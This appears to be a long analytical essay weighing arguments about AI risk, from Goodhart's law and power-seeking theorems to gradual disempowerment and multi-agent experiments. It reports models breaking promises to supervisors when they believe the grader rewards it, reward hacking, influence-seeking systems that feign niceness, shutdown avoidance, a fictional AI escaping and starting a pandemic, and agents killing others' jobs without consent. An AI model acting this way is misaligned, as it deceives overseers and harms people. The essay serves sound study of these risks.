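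Grace imagines a series of machines for keeping a room at 68 degrees. It starts with a thermostat, continues with one that also controls the windows, and ends with a system that builds a mining empire to pay for better heating. Businesses want AI that pursues objectives without constant direction, so they have a reason to move some way along this series. But they also have a reason to stop early, since employers often prefer staff who reliably follow rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways.

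Some writers expect AI systems to become more coherent by themselves, because a system with inconsistent preferences gains from making them consistent. Grace doubts that this is guaranteed. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges and pears inconsistently, so it decides to value them equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so it is no more coherent than before.

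The city's adviser can steer without being a strict maximiser. But the argument depends on the adviser looking for a way round the council's next decision, and it might not do so if it isn't a strict maximiser.

### What training instils

Training has to determine an AI's target if capability doesn't. But a model can behave well in training for more than one reason. In one well-known experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each game level learned to run right rather than seek the coin. Both strategies worked equally well until the researchers moved the coin.

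*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models aim for a high score from the grader, the automated process that evaluates their outputs. This mistaken target could affect almost any task. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

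The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The results for the promise were:

| Snapshot | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

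So the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. On 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training, although the strength of the trend varied. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to make the problem worse, because working out what the grader rewards scores well in many environments.

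*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simplified mathematical model. A trick suited to one kind of task earns reward only on that kind, while reasoning about reward can earn it on many. In the model, reward-seeking that is very rare at first can still become dominant if training is varied enough. This is awkward for developers because adding more varied examples is also the standard way to teach an AI the right lesson.

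However, the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two training runs may differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce reward-seeking.

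Researchers are also getting better at predicting what training will do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies an equation from population genetics to two measurements taken before reinforcement learning begins: how common a behaviour is, and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single run, the equation predicted whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour. In December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced trait selection decomposition, a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. If such methods work on large models, developers could identify the pressure producing a bad trait and change that pressure. But they first have to think of the trait and be able to recognise it, and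 a model that pursues the grader's approval can look the same as one that pursues the intended target.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more optimistic because language models understand morality well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this if it were a superintelligence with that goal, and it refused for sensible reasons. This is some evidence that a model won't take a badly worded instruction literally. But knowing what people value is part of having an accurate picture of the world, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable AI to have anyway. The late snapshot of o3 broke its promise even in cases where it acknowledged in its reasoning that this conflicted with its developers'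 wishes.

Better evidence for optimism comes from attempts to train good targets directly. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios could improve traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, with benefits on several other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. They got much weaker results on other models, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve. Training can clearly move a model's behaviour in the intended direction, but it is harder to show that it does so reliably, because a model that was seeking reward would also have a reason to do well on the tests.

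### How a nearly right target goes wrong

People often have to use a proxy for what they value. For example, they might use journey times to measure the quality of a housing plan. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to become less reliable once someone optimises for it.

Suppose the council can choose from 1,000 housing plans whose true value to residents follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The council can't see the true value, but it has a score for each plan:

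score = value + error

The errors are independent of the values and vary by the same amount. If the council could pick the plan with the highest value, that plan would on average be 3.2 standard deviations better than a typical one. If it picks the plan with the highest score, the winner scores about 4.6 on the same scale. Because value and error vary equally, on average half of that score is error, and the chosen plan is only about 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical one.

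The council has lost almost a third of the possible gain, but it has still done far better than it would have by choosing at random. Picking one plan in 1,000 takes about 10 bits of optimisation. If the council applies more pressure and picks the highest-scoring of a million plans, the expected value rises to about 3.4. Here, optimising a flawed target more strongly improves the expected outcome, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires.

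The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose half the errors are still smaller than 1, but among the large ones, doubling the size only halves the frequency (the Cauchy distribution behaves like this). If the council picks the highest-scoring of ten plans, it gains about 0.4 standard deviations of value. With 1,000 plans, the extra pressure reduces the gain to less than 0.01, because the highest score almost always comes from an enormous error. Some researchers have therefore proposed *quantilisers*, which choose at random from the better options instead of taking the best.

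Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard in training language models, a penalty for straying too far from the original model's behaviour. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward with very little penalty while being no more useful than before training.

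Even so, losing the whole gain would only leave the council with an average plan, which isn't a disaster. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, explains why the result might be much worse with a superintelligence, which would search through possible arrangements of all the matter it could reach. If its target and ours stop being correlated at the extremes, we should expect the arrangement it picks to be about as good for us as a random one. A random arrangement of matter contains no people, whereas planners design even an average housing plan for people to live in.

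A slightly wrong target can also be safe. If the council's scores are never off by more than 0.1 for any plan, the plan with the highest score is at most 0.2 worse than the best one, however many plans there are. Strong optimisation can do great harm only if the target is very wrong somewhere. The argument is therefore about targets that are nearly right in every case the developers have checked but badly wrong in cases they haven't.

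#### Leaving something out

A target might be wrong in this way because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, models this possibility. In the model, people value several features of the world, all of which need limited resources, but the AI's proxy counts only some of them. The AI keeps raising the proxy until it has used up the spare resources. After that, it can raise the proxy further only by taking resources from the omitted features, and it eventually drives those features to their minimum.

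For example, suppose the city has 16 square kilometres of land for homes and parks, and the value to residents is the base-2 logarithm of the area of homes plus the base-2 logarithm of the area of parks. The best division is eight of each, which is worth 6. At first, the city has two of each and the rest is empty. If an AI then maximises homes alone, the value changes as follows:

| Stage | Homes (sq km) | Parks (sq km) | Value to residents |
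|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Empty land used up | 14 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Half the parks built over | 15 | 1 | 3.9 |
| A quarter of a square kilometre of park left | 15.75 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Almost no park left | 15.99 | 0.01 | −2.6 |

The residents would be delighted at first, because pursuing the proxy benefits them greatly while there is empty land. The harm begins when homes and parks start to compete for space. As the last of the parks disappears, the value falls without limit.

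The result holds only if people want more of every feature, every feature uses up resources, and the AI can keep going. For the harm to be unlimited, losing the last of the omitted feature must also outweigh any gain elsewhere. If we use square roots instead of logarithms, covering every park with homes leaves a value of 4, which is worse than the best possible 5.7 but better than the 2.8 the city started with. Whether an omission is disastrous therefore depends on how badly people need the thing omitted, and they can do without parks more easily than without oxygen.

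Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that people can do better by updating the proxy while the AI is working. The residents could add parks to the target once they noticed the parks shrinking. This works only if the AI keeps accepting updates.

Joar Skalse and colleagues later studied when a proxy is safe, meaning that improving the proxy can never make things worse by the true standard. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), they proved that a proxy is almost never safe if the AI can choose any policy, including random mixtures of policies. The proxy would have to rank all policies exactly as the true standard does, unless one of the two rated all policies equally. If the AI has only a limited set of policies to choose from, a proxy can be safe without matching the true standard exactly. The theorem shows that harm is possible with nearly every imperfect proxy, but not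 how much harm to expect.

#### Is human value fragile?

Yudkowsky has argued that leaving one thing out of a description of human values could make the future worthless. If the description omits boredom, an AI might replay a single perfect experience for ever. Grace replies that you could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs hardly ever do. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, but an AI that learned those values from a lot of data probably wouldn't.

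This is a good reason to doubt that modern AI will make the crude omissions in Yudkowsky's examples. But an image generator is trained to produce typical faces. If you instead search for the image that a face-recognition program rates highest, you may get something no person would recognise as a face. The worry about strong optimisation is about searches of this kind, so it matters whether future AI will behave more like the generator or the search.

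In the comment *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a reader of Carlsmith's essay objected to comparing a proxy with the truth, arguing that people don't have a set of true values to be found. Any account of what they value depends on choices, such as what to do when they say different things at different times. If so, there may be no exact target for developers to miss. Strong optimisation could still be dangerous, because the result could horrify people. But the argument suggests treating any account of human values as a scientific model, and not relying on it far outside the conditions it was tested in.

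### Would people be unable to correct it?

The city can tolerate a bad target if the council can change it. Outcomes stop depending on what people want only if the AI also keeps steering towards its target after people try to stop it. None of the four premises includes this condition.

People usually fill this gap with *instrumental convergence*, the argument, which Crawford questioned, that an AI with almost any goal would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose an agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or stay on and settle in any of three others. Across all the ways of assigning four different rewards to these four states, shutting down gets the highest reward in only a quarter. In the other three-quarters, the agent does best by staying on.

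Turner and colleagues proved a more general result for agents that move between a finite number of states. Roughly, if one action makes available at least a copy of every future that another does, the first action is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards. They define an agent's power as roughly how well it can expect to do across a range of possible rewards, so keeping options open counts as gaining power. They also conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

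Thorstad objects that the theorems concern which actions would *help* an agent achieve its goals, while the argument needs agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. More money would help Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He adds that power in Turner's sense is just the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales also benefits from it.

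Thorstad next objects that the threat seems too easy to remove. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. In the example above, if Dreamland has nine states and staying on still leads to three, then Dreamland contains the best state in three-quarters of the arrangements. By the same reasoning, most agents should choose to count sheep. A defender of the theorem could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. Thorstad agrees, but then we can no longer predict much about what an agent will do from the number of available states.

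Thorstad's final objection is the strongest. The theorem counts rearrangements of an agent's values, but an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would give someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become such a person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an AI's training might make most of the rearranged values very unlikely.

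The reply depends on how well training determines a system's targets. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) considered only goals that fit an agent's rewards in training. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, an agent with such a goal would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad, but the proof assumes that training makes none of these goals more likely than the others. The experiments on o3 suggest a specific error, a tendency to follow the grader, rather than a random choice among the goals that fit. Finding out whether such a system would resist correction therefore requires studying that tendency, not just counting possible goals.

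Carlsmith, who takes the risk from AI seriously, calls the claim that AI systems will strongly converge on dangerous power-seeking one of the weaker parts of the case. An agent whose goals need few resources, or end next week, has much less to gain from ruling the world. He also notes that being willing to accept power if it required no sacrifice and nothing unethical is very different from trying to become a dictator.

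Even an AI that did resist might fail. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Jakub Kraus (2025) discusses their story of Sable, a fictional AI that steals a copy of itself, gets access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that people would have a chance to stop it at each step, for example with better security or other AI systems that monitor its messages. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that people wouldn't be able to align those other systems well enough to keep them on our side, which makes this defence depend on training again.

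The reviewer in Reason goes further and argues that societies and economies are too complex for anyone to steer. Some systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the quickest way to find out what they will do is to let them run. More intelligence wouldn't help an AI predict these systems. But an AI can steer without a detailed forecast if it corrects errors as they appear, as a thermostat does. Complexity would still make some targets unreachable, and it would slow an AI down wherever feedback takes years to arrive, as with housing.

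So the conclusion follows only for an AI that keeps pursuing its target in unfamiliar situations, even when people try to correct it, and that they are unable to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such an AI wouldn't need to govern anyone, but they have not shown that greater capability alone will produce one.

### Would other people be any safer?

If strong optimisation of slightly different values is disastrous, it should be disastrous whether the optimiser is a machine or a human. Carlsmith asks how many humans the argument applies to. Yudkowsky thinks a future without boredom, or one in which people live out pleasant illusions, would have lost almost everything of value. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with such a future. If they still felt that way after careful reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard, giving one of them unlimited power would be about as bad as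 giving it to an AI that only makes paperclips.

People who agree in ordinary life may disagree completely at the extremes. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would support the same hospital. But with control over the whole universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss, and the negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Two classical utilitarians might also disagree about which kind of pleasure to fill it with. Taken far enough, this reasoning implies that you should trust nobody but yourself, and not even your future self if a book changes your mind.

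Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks that many people would do much better with such power than a paperclip maker. He uses the conclusion to question the premises. One response is that human beings would come to share nearly the same values if they reflected for long enough, as Yudkowsky hoped in his proposal for a benevolent AI. Carlsmith calls this "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Another response, which Grace gives, is that values can differ somewhat without disaster, because human values form a region and not a single point. An AI whose values fell within that region would be no worse for you, on average, than a future controlled by some other person. But anyone who gives this response has dropped the claim that a target must be exactly right, and has to work out how far an AI's values could differ from ours without disaster.

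Yudkowsky could reply that people are far more like one another than like any AI. This is probably true of AI in general, but less obviously true of a system that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But the mathematics of Goodhart's law applies to people too, so similarity helps only if it keeps their values close together in extreme cases, which nobody has tested.

For Carlsmith, this makes the problem look more like one of power than of values. People have always had different values, and they live together partly because nobody can impose theirs on everyone else. Laws, rival institutions and the need to trade limit what any one person can do. On this view, the frightening part of the argument is the assumption that a single agent will optimise the whole future without opposition.

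A reader of the essay argued further that if it were bad for you whenever the world gained more powerful agents with different values, population growth would be bad for you too, since it reduces your share of power. Yet few people would be better off on an Earth with 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion, because the others invent, produce and trade things. Someone else replied that people benefit from one another in this way because most of them care about each other at least a little and follow shared rules even when nobody is watching. Society can function with a small minority who lie and steal whenever they can get away with it, but it might not if 90 per cent of people did so.

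Carlsmith also warns against taking too much comfort from a balance of power. Several AI systems with different targets might keep each other in check and still leave nothing for people, who could lose their say even if no single system took control. He writes that if agents indifferent to you hold nearly all the power, it would be unsurprising if they treated you badly. He concludes that goodness doesn't need absolute power, but does need enough power of its own to protect itself.

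## Pressure from many AI systems with no single steerer

Suppose the city's advice system loses its monopoly, and twenty companies sell rival products. Each company keeps whichever version of its product brings in the most renewed subscriptions, and none of the new systems ranks housing plans by journey time or anything else. Builders renew when their schemes get through committee, so the versions that survive tend to suggest schemes nobody will oppose, such as plain blocks in neighbourhoods where few people write letters of objection. Ten years later, most of the city's new homes are in those neighbourhoods, although nobody aimed for this and no single system did much to cause it.

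In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a whole world going this way. He thought an AI catastrophe probably wouldn't look like a malicious system suddenly taking over. His alternative starts from the fact that trial and error works best for goals people can measure quickly. Someone can learn how to get Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. They can't learn this way how to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he hopes for, because they can't quickly measure whether the help was good.

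Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects measurable goals to crowd out those that are hard to measure. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Goodhart's law would apply to the whole economy. People would correct the measures for a while, but correcting them would eventually become too complicated, and people would hand the task to machines that pursued yet another measure. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer for some time.

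Christiano also worries about influence-seeking systems. Such a system has a reason to do well in training, because good results earn it more influence. If people then give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain it. These systems might behave well until a war or a natural disaster made so many automated systems fail at once that people couldn't recover. He says he doesn't know how common influence-seekers would be. He finds it somewhat reassuring that training changes successful systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

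Influence-seekers that outcompete other systems push the world up a single ordering, which ranks outcomes by how much influence the influence-seekers have. The pursuit of measurable goals is harder to classify because each system ranks outcomes by its own measure, such as profit or reported crime, and millions of these orderings need not combine into one for the whole world.

### When institutions no longer need people

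*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI sought power. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people direct them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to work in them. The need for workers is a reason to look after people even when nobody demands it, but AI could remove that need.

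The process would start when companies replace staff with cheaper AI, which forces their rivals to do the same. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work will move away from what people value even while every team still includes a person. As human work loses its value, people lose their wages and their say in company decisions.

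Cultures have so far had to be compatible with people staying alive and productive, because beliefs that stopped people from working tended to die out with them. That limit would no longer apply once AI systems produced most of what people read and watch. Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, but a state that taxed automated companies and ran on software could ignore its citizens much more easily. Politicians might still sign the laws, but AI systems would draft them, interpret them and advise on which ones to pass.

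Each change makes the others harder to reverse, even if no AI disobeys anyone. Workers who have lost their bargaining power might turn to the state for help when the state no longer needs them. In the city, the council might dismiss its planners because the twenty products are cheaper, and lose the people who would have noticed what was happening to the quiet neighbourhoods.

People might understandably agree to every step. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), Richard Ngo defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others are hostile. He points out that the short-term benefits of efficiency are easy to count, while longer-term benefits are hard to capture in economic frameworks. The council's accounts would show what it saved on planners' salaries, but not what it lost by depending on the companies.

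### Would owners and voters keep control?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) accepts that most people might lose power this way, but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them, which governments could tax. Their spending would also influence the culture that AI systems produced. The leaders of a few dominant countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI assistants whether they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough leaders to make a deal. If AI is aligned (it does what people intend), Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

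Defenders of the paper replied that owners depend on a state that enforces property rights. A pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing to fall back on, unlike a worker, who can earn more after losing her savings. They also argued that culture shapes what consumers want, so even wealthy consumers don't choose independently of it. And someone can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends it. A critic of this example observed that English kings noticed they were losing power, since Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed. That looks more like an open struggle than a gradual loss of power.

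*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that several parties can lose control at the same time without anyone or anything gaining it. Drivers in a traffic jam, for example, have all lost control over when they arrive, and nobody has gained it. So Davidson can't establish that some group would stay in charge just by showing that no AI had taken over. His argument depends on the leaders seeing the danger and acting on it, as he says they would.

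One defender imagined two competing groups of people, of which only the more powerful survives the week. The first group tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The second gives its AI the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first group would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power. A critic answered that the condition might be almost no handicap, because an aligned AI could compete just as hard as any other and let people decide later how to use what it gained. Making the AI trustworthy might set the second group back at first, but after that the group could keep up.

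The size of this cost matters less than whether people pay it once or repeatedly. Suppose companies that keep people in charge have 90 per cent of the market. If doing so costs them a tenth of their size once, and they then grow as fast as their rivals, they will hold 89 per cent from then on. But suppose control also slows them down, so that they grow by 3 per cent with each new generation of AI while their rivals grow by 5 per cent. Then:

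(companies with people in charge ÷ companies without) after n generations = 9 × (1.03 ÷ 1.05)^n

After twenty years, the companies with people in charge would still hold 86 per cent of the market with one generation a year, but only 8 per cent with one generation a month. Davidson's objection is strong if these companies are set back once but weak if they are set back repeatedly, and neither side has measured which is closer to the truth.

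In the version of the argument that Davidson finds most plausible, about twenty AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and people increasingly buy AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Those who want the truth become a shrinking minority. This scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. Davidson doubts that AI would stay that way for long, because people could have millions of AI systems work on alignment.

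### What competition rewards

Competition can push companies towards providing excellent care homes or selling addictive games, depending on what customers reward. In one case in the formal model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), competition between AI systems raises the share of resources that goes to people, up to a limit, because it affects the price of what people supply. Generosity works less well in the model, because each system that cares about people benefits when another helps them and would rather leave the giving to others. A system gives only if every system that cares more about people has already given all it has.

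*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models what happens to a population of AI systems after direct human control ends. The outcome depends on how accurately people's remaining choices reward aligned systems. If people can identify these systems well enough by the time control ends, alignment spreads. If they learn to do so only later, aligned systems have to recover from a smaller share, and if they never learn, the least aligned type eventually dominates. The population tends towards the fastest-growing type whatever its initial mix, so starting with mostly aligned systems doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Alignment can erode faster when there are more AI generations per human generation.

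These results are about equations, and nobody has observed such a population. But they show that competition favours something when it repeatedly copies one kind of system and discards another, even if none of the competitors chose it. So it isn't enough to reply that competition has no target.

People could also change what gets rewarded by fighting back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He considers this historically implausible. Just as customers' belief that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail, he argues, the expectation that AI will displace people could start a major social conflict before AI has done so. Christiano expects resistance, but thinks that popular movements would be badly aimed and that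 countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička is right that this needs more argument, since a country might also persuade or force its rivals to slow down.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

People have begun to test on a small scale whether separate AI agents, each doing its own job, produce results nobody wants. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where several users had to share something scarce. In one arrangement, a single agent served all the users. In the other, each user had their own agent, and the agents could usually message one another. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four simulated settings.

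| Setting | What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers running jobs overnight | A budget for AI use | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers fixing code before a release | Time on test machines | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | The appointment calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% |

The first two rows compare the value of the finished work with the best possible value. The clinic row gives the share of cases in which an agent booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced patient. In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication, and a single agent met it about twice as often as a team did.

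The teams failed in different ways. As the groups of researchers grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. When Opus 5 teams at the clinic missed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 per cent of cases. The personal assistants often placed the order before reading the message containing the request.

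This is evidence that agents can serve their own users and still leave the group worse off, but not of optimisation pressure, because no single ordering would have predicted both the idle researchers' agents and the hasty dinner bookings. Simple repairs also worked. Forcing an assistant to read its messages before placing an order fixed 73 per cent of the runs that Opus 5 teams had previously failed, while just rerunning them fixed 46 per cent. With better instructions, the clinic teams beat the single agent.

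One result suggests how pressure might arise. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, runs with unwanted interference usually finished more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it. A company that kept whichever agents got the most done might therefore end up with agents that kill other people's jobs, even if it never wanted them to. The researchers didn't test this, and they relied on a Claude model to judge whether the agents had consent.

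### A world that somebody steers

*The Choice Transition*, an essay on the long-run course of history, asks what it would take for anyone to choose that course. Physics, biological evolution and early culture shaped the world without foresight. People can look ahead, and they have planned railways and eradicated smallpox. But they rarely steer the world on the scale of a century. People in the 1870s, for example, presumably weren't hoping for nuclear weapons and climate change. Steering over that long is rare because people don't understand events well enough, care mostly about nearer things and find it hard to coordinate.

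The transition described in *The Choice Transition* would come when some powerful agent or coalition could foresee how new forces arise, cared about the long term and could coordinate. A democracy with well-informed voters might qualify, even if its factions kept disagreeing, as long as they could prevent changes that none of them wanted. The paper describes such a shift as very likely at some point and unlikely ever to be reversed, since those in control could stop rival forces from emerging.

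AI could improve forecasts and negotiations. For example, two governments could give their secrets to AI negotiators that strike a fair bargain and are then deleted. But AI could also make deliberate choice harder. A company can currently act on its owners' values partly because its rivals are also inefficient and have owners and staff with consciences. Competitors run by AI might be neither inefficient nor restrained by conscience.

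The essay's least secure claim is that the shift would be permanent. To stay in control, a coalition would have to foresee changes both within itself and outside, and no government has come close to doing that for long. The essay also acknowledges that the shift might not be good. A small group that steered the whole future would dominate everyone else in Pettit's sense, though people can also lose choices in a world that nobody steers.

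### Telling drift from pressure

*The Choice Transition* contrasts blind forces with deliberate steering, but a blind force such as natural selection can still exert optimisation pressure, as long as it favours outcomes according to some ranking. If twenty AI products change the city in ways that fit no ranking anyone could have written down beforehand, that is "drift", however large or unwelcome the change. Biologists use the same word when a gene becomes more or less common through chance rather than selection.

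Selection for profit or growth can supply an ordering. In the city, it favours products that win renewals. Flint's definition needs no separate optimiser, so the companies, the builders and the council could together form a system that steers towards renewals, with homes in quiet neighbourhoods as a by-product. *The Choice Transition* gives the example of factory farming, which grew out of many people's wish to eat meat but which many people find repugnant.

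Comparing several cities would help, since drift should take them in different directions while selection should push them the same way. But similar results wouldn't be enough to show selection, because AI systems can also make the same choices when they are set up alike. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services, A and B, which could together have completed eight jobs. In all 24 runs of one version, every agent chose A, so they completed six jobs and left B idle. No agent preferred this outcome. They all chose A because they had identical instructions and couldn't see one another's choices. The city's twenty products might share a bias for a similar reason. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that three companies' models accounted for 88 per cent of businesses'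 use of language models through programming interfaces.

A better test is to block the usual route, as with the land beside the busiest station, and see whether another emerges in the market. Here the suspected ordering is the number of renewals. The council could require an independent survey of residents for every large scheme, so that builders could no longer get easy approval in quiet neighbourhoods. Renewals would probably fall. If they recovered because the surviving products had learned to suggest blocks just small enough to avoid the survey, that would be good evidence of pressure. If they stayed low even though there were other ways to win approval, selection would be weak or absent. The housing map alone couldn't distinguish these cases, because building might move out of the quiet neighbourhoods in both.

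The same test applies to gradual disempowerment. Suppose a country required judges to be human, or gave workers seats on company boards. If companies that evaded these rules kept growing faster than others, and found a new loophole whenever one was closed, then selection for growth would be pushing people out of decision-making. If the rules held and people kept their influence, their earlier losses of influence would look more like drift.

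## What has been measured of AI influence on people

Nobody has yet run this test on a country, but researchers have measured how AI systems change what individual people think and do. The influence might be unintended, as when a chatbot changes its users' habits. A company might also instruct a chatbot to argue for a policy, or a model might decide for itself to pressure someone. Only the last case would directly show an AI steering people toward a target of its own.

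Some of the earliest work concerned digital platforms. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measured a firm's ability to change the people who use its algorithms. In words, the definition is:

performative power = the largest average change in users that any action open to the firm would cause

Suppose the company behind the city's advice system could give planners any of three new survey lists. Compared with the present list, these would move 2, 5 and 30 homes in every hundred to a different site. The company's performative power is the largest of these effects, 30 homes in a hundred, even if it never changes the list.

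By default, the definition compares against what users do under the firm's present system, so it misses any influence the firm already has. If the present list favours sites near stations, the homes it has already moved there don't count as influence.

In a simple theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopoly has the most performative power. Personalisation increases a firm's power, while competition and outside options reduce it. A firm with little power does best by adapting to people as they are, but a firm with a lot of power can profit by changing them. Rival products would therefore weaken the company's power over the city, although twenty rivals that all pursue renewals could still push it in one direction.

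In 2024, Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt measured the performative power of search engines in a field experiment. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results, and the researchers compared their clicks with those on pages the extension left unchanged. The top result lost a large share of its clicks when the extension moved it down the page. But the experiment didn't measure what people came to believe, and it tested lists of links rather than single chatbot answers, where people can't scroll down to see what was ranked lower.

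### Influence nobody intended

People seem to be picking up some of the words that chatbots favour. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied recordings of academic talks and reported in 2024 that speakers had begun to use words such as "delve" and "meticulous" more often after ChatGPT's release. They compared usage with the trend before the release, which is a weaker baseline than a randomly chosen comparison group. Some speakers may also have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write. This influence has no obvious target, since nobody seems to have wanted people to say "delve" more often.

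*Who's in Charge?* examines a more serious kind of unintended influence. Researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot in one week of December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

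The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure them into putting economic needs above nature when that isn't what they value. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their view. Taking advice or losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, doesn't in itself count as disempowerment.

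A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the person's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

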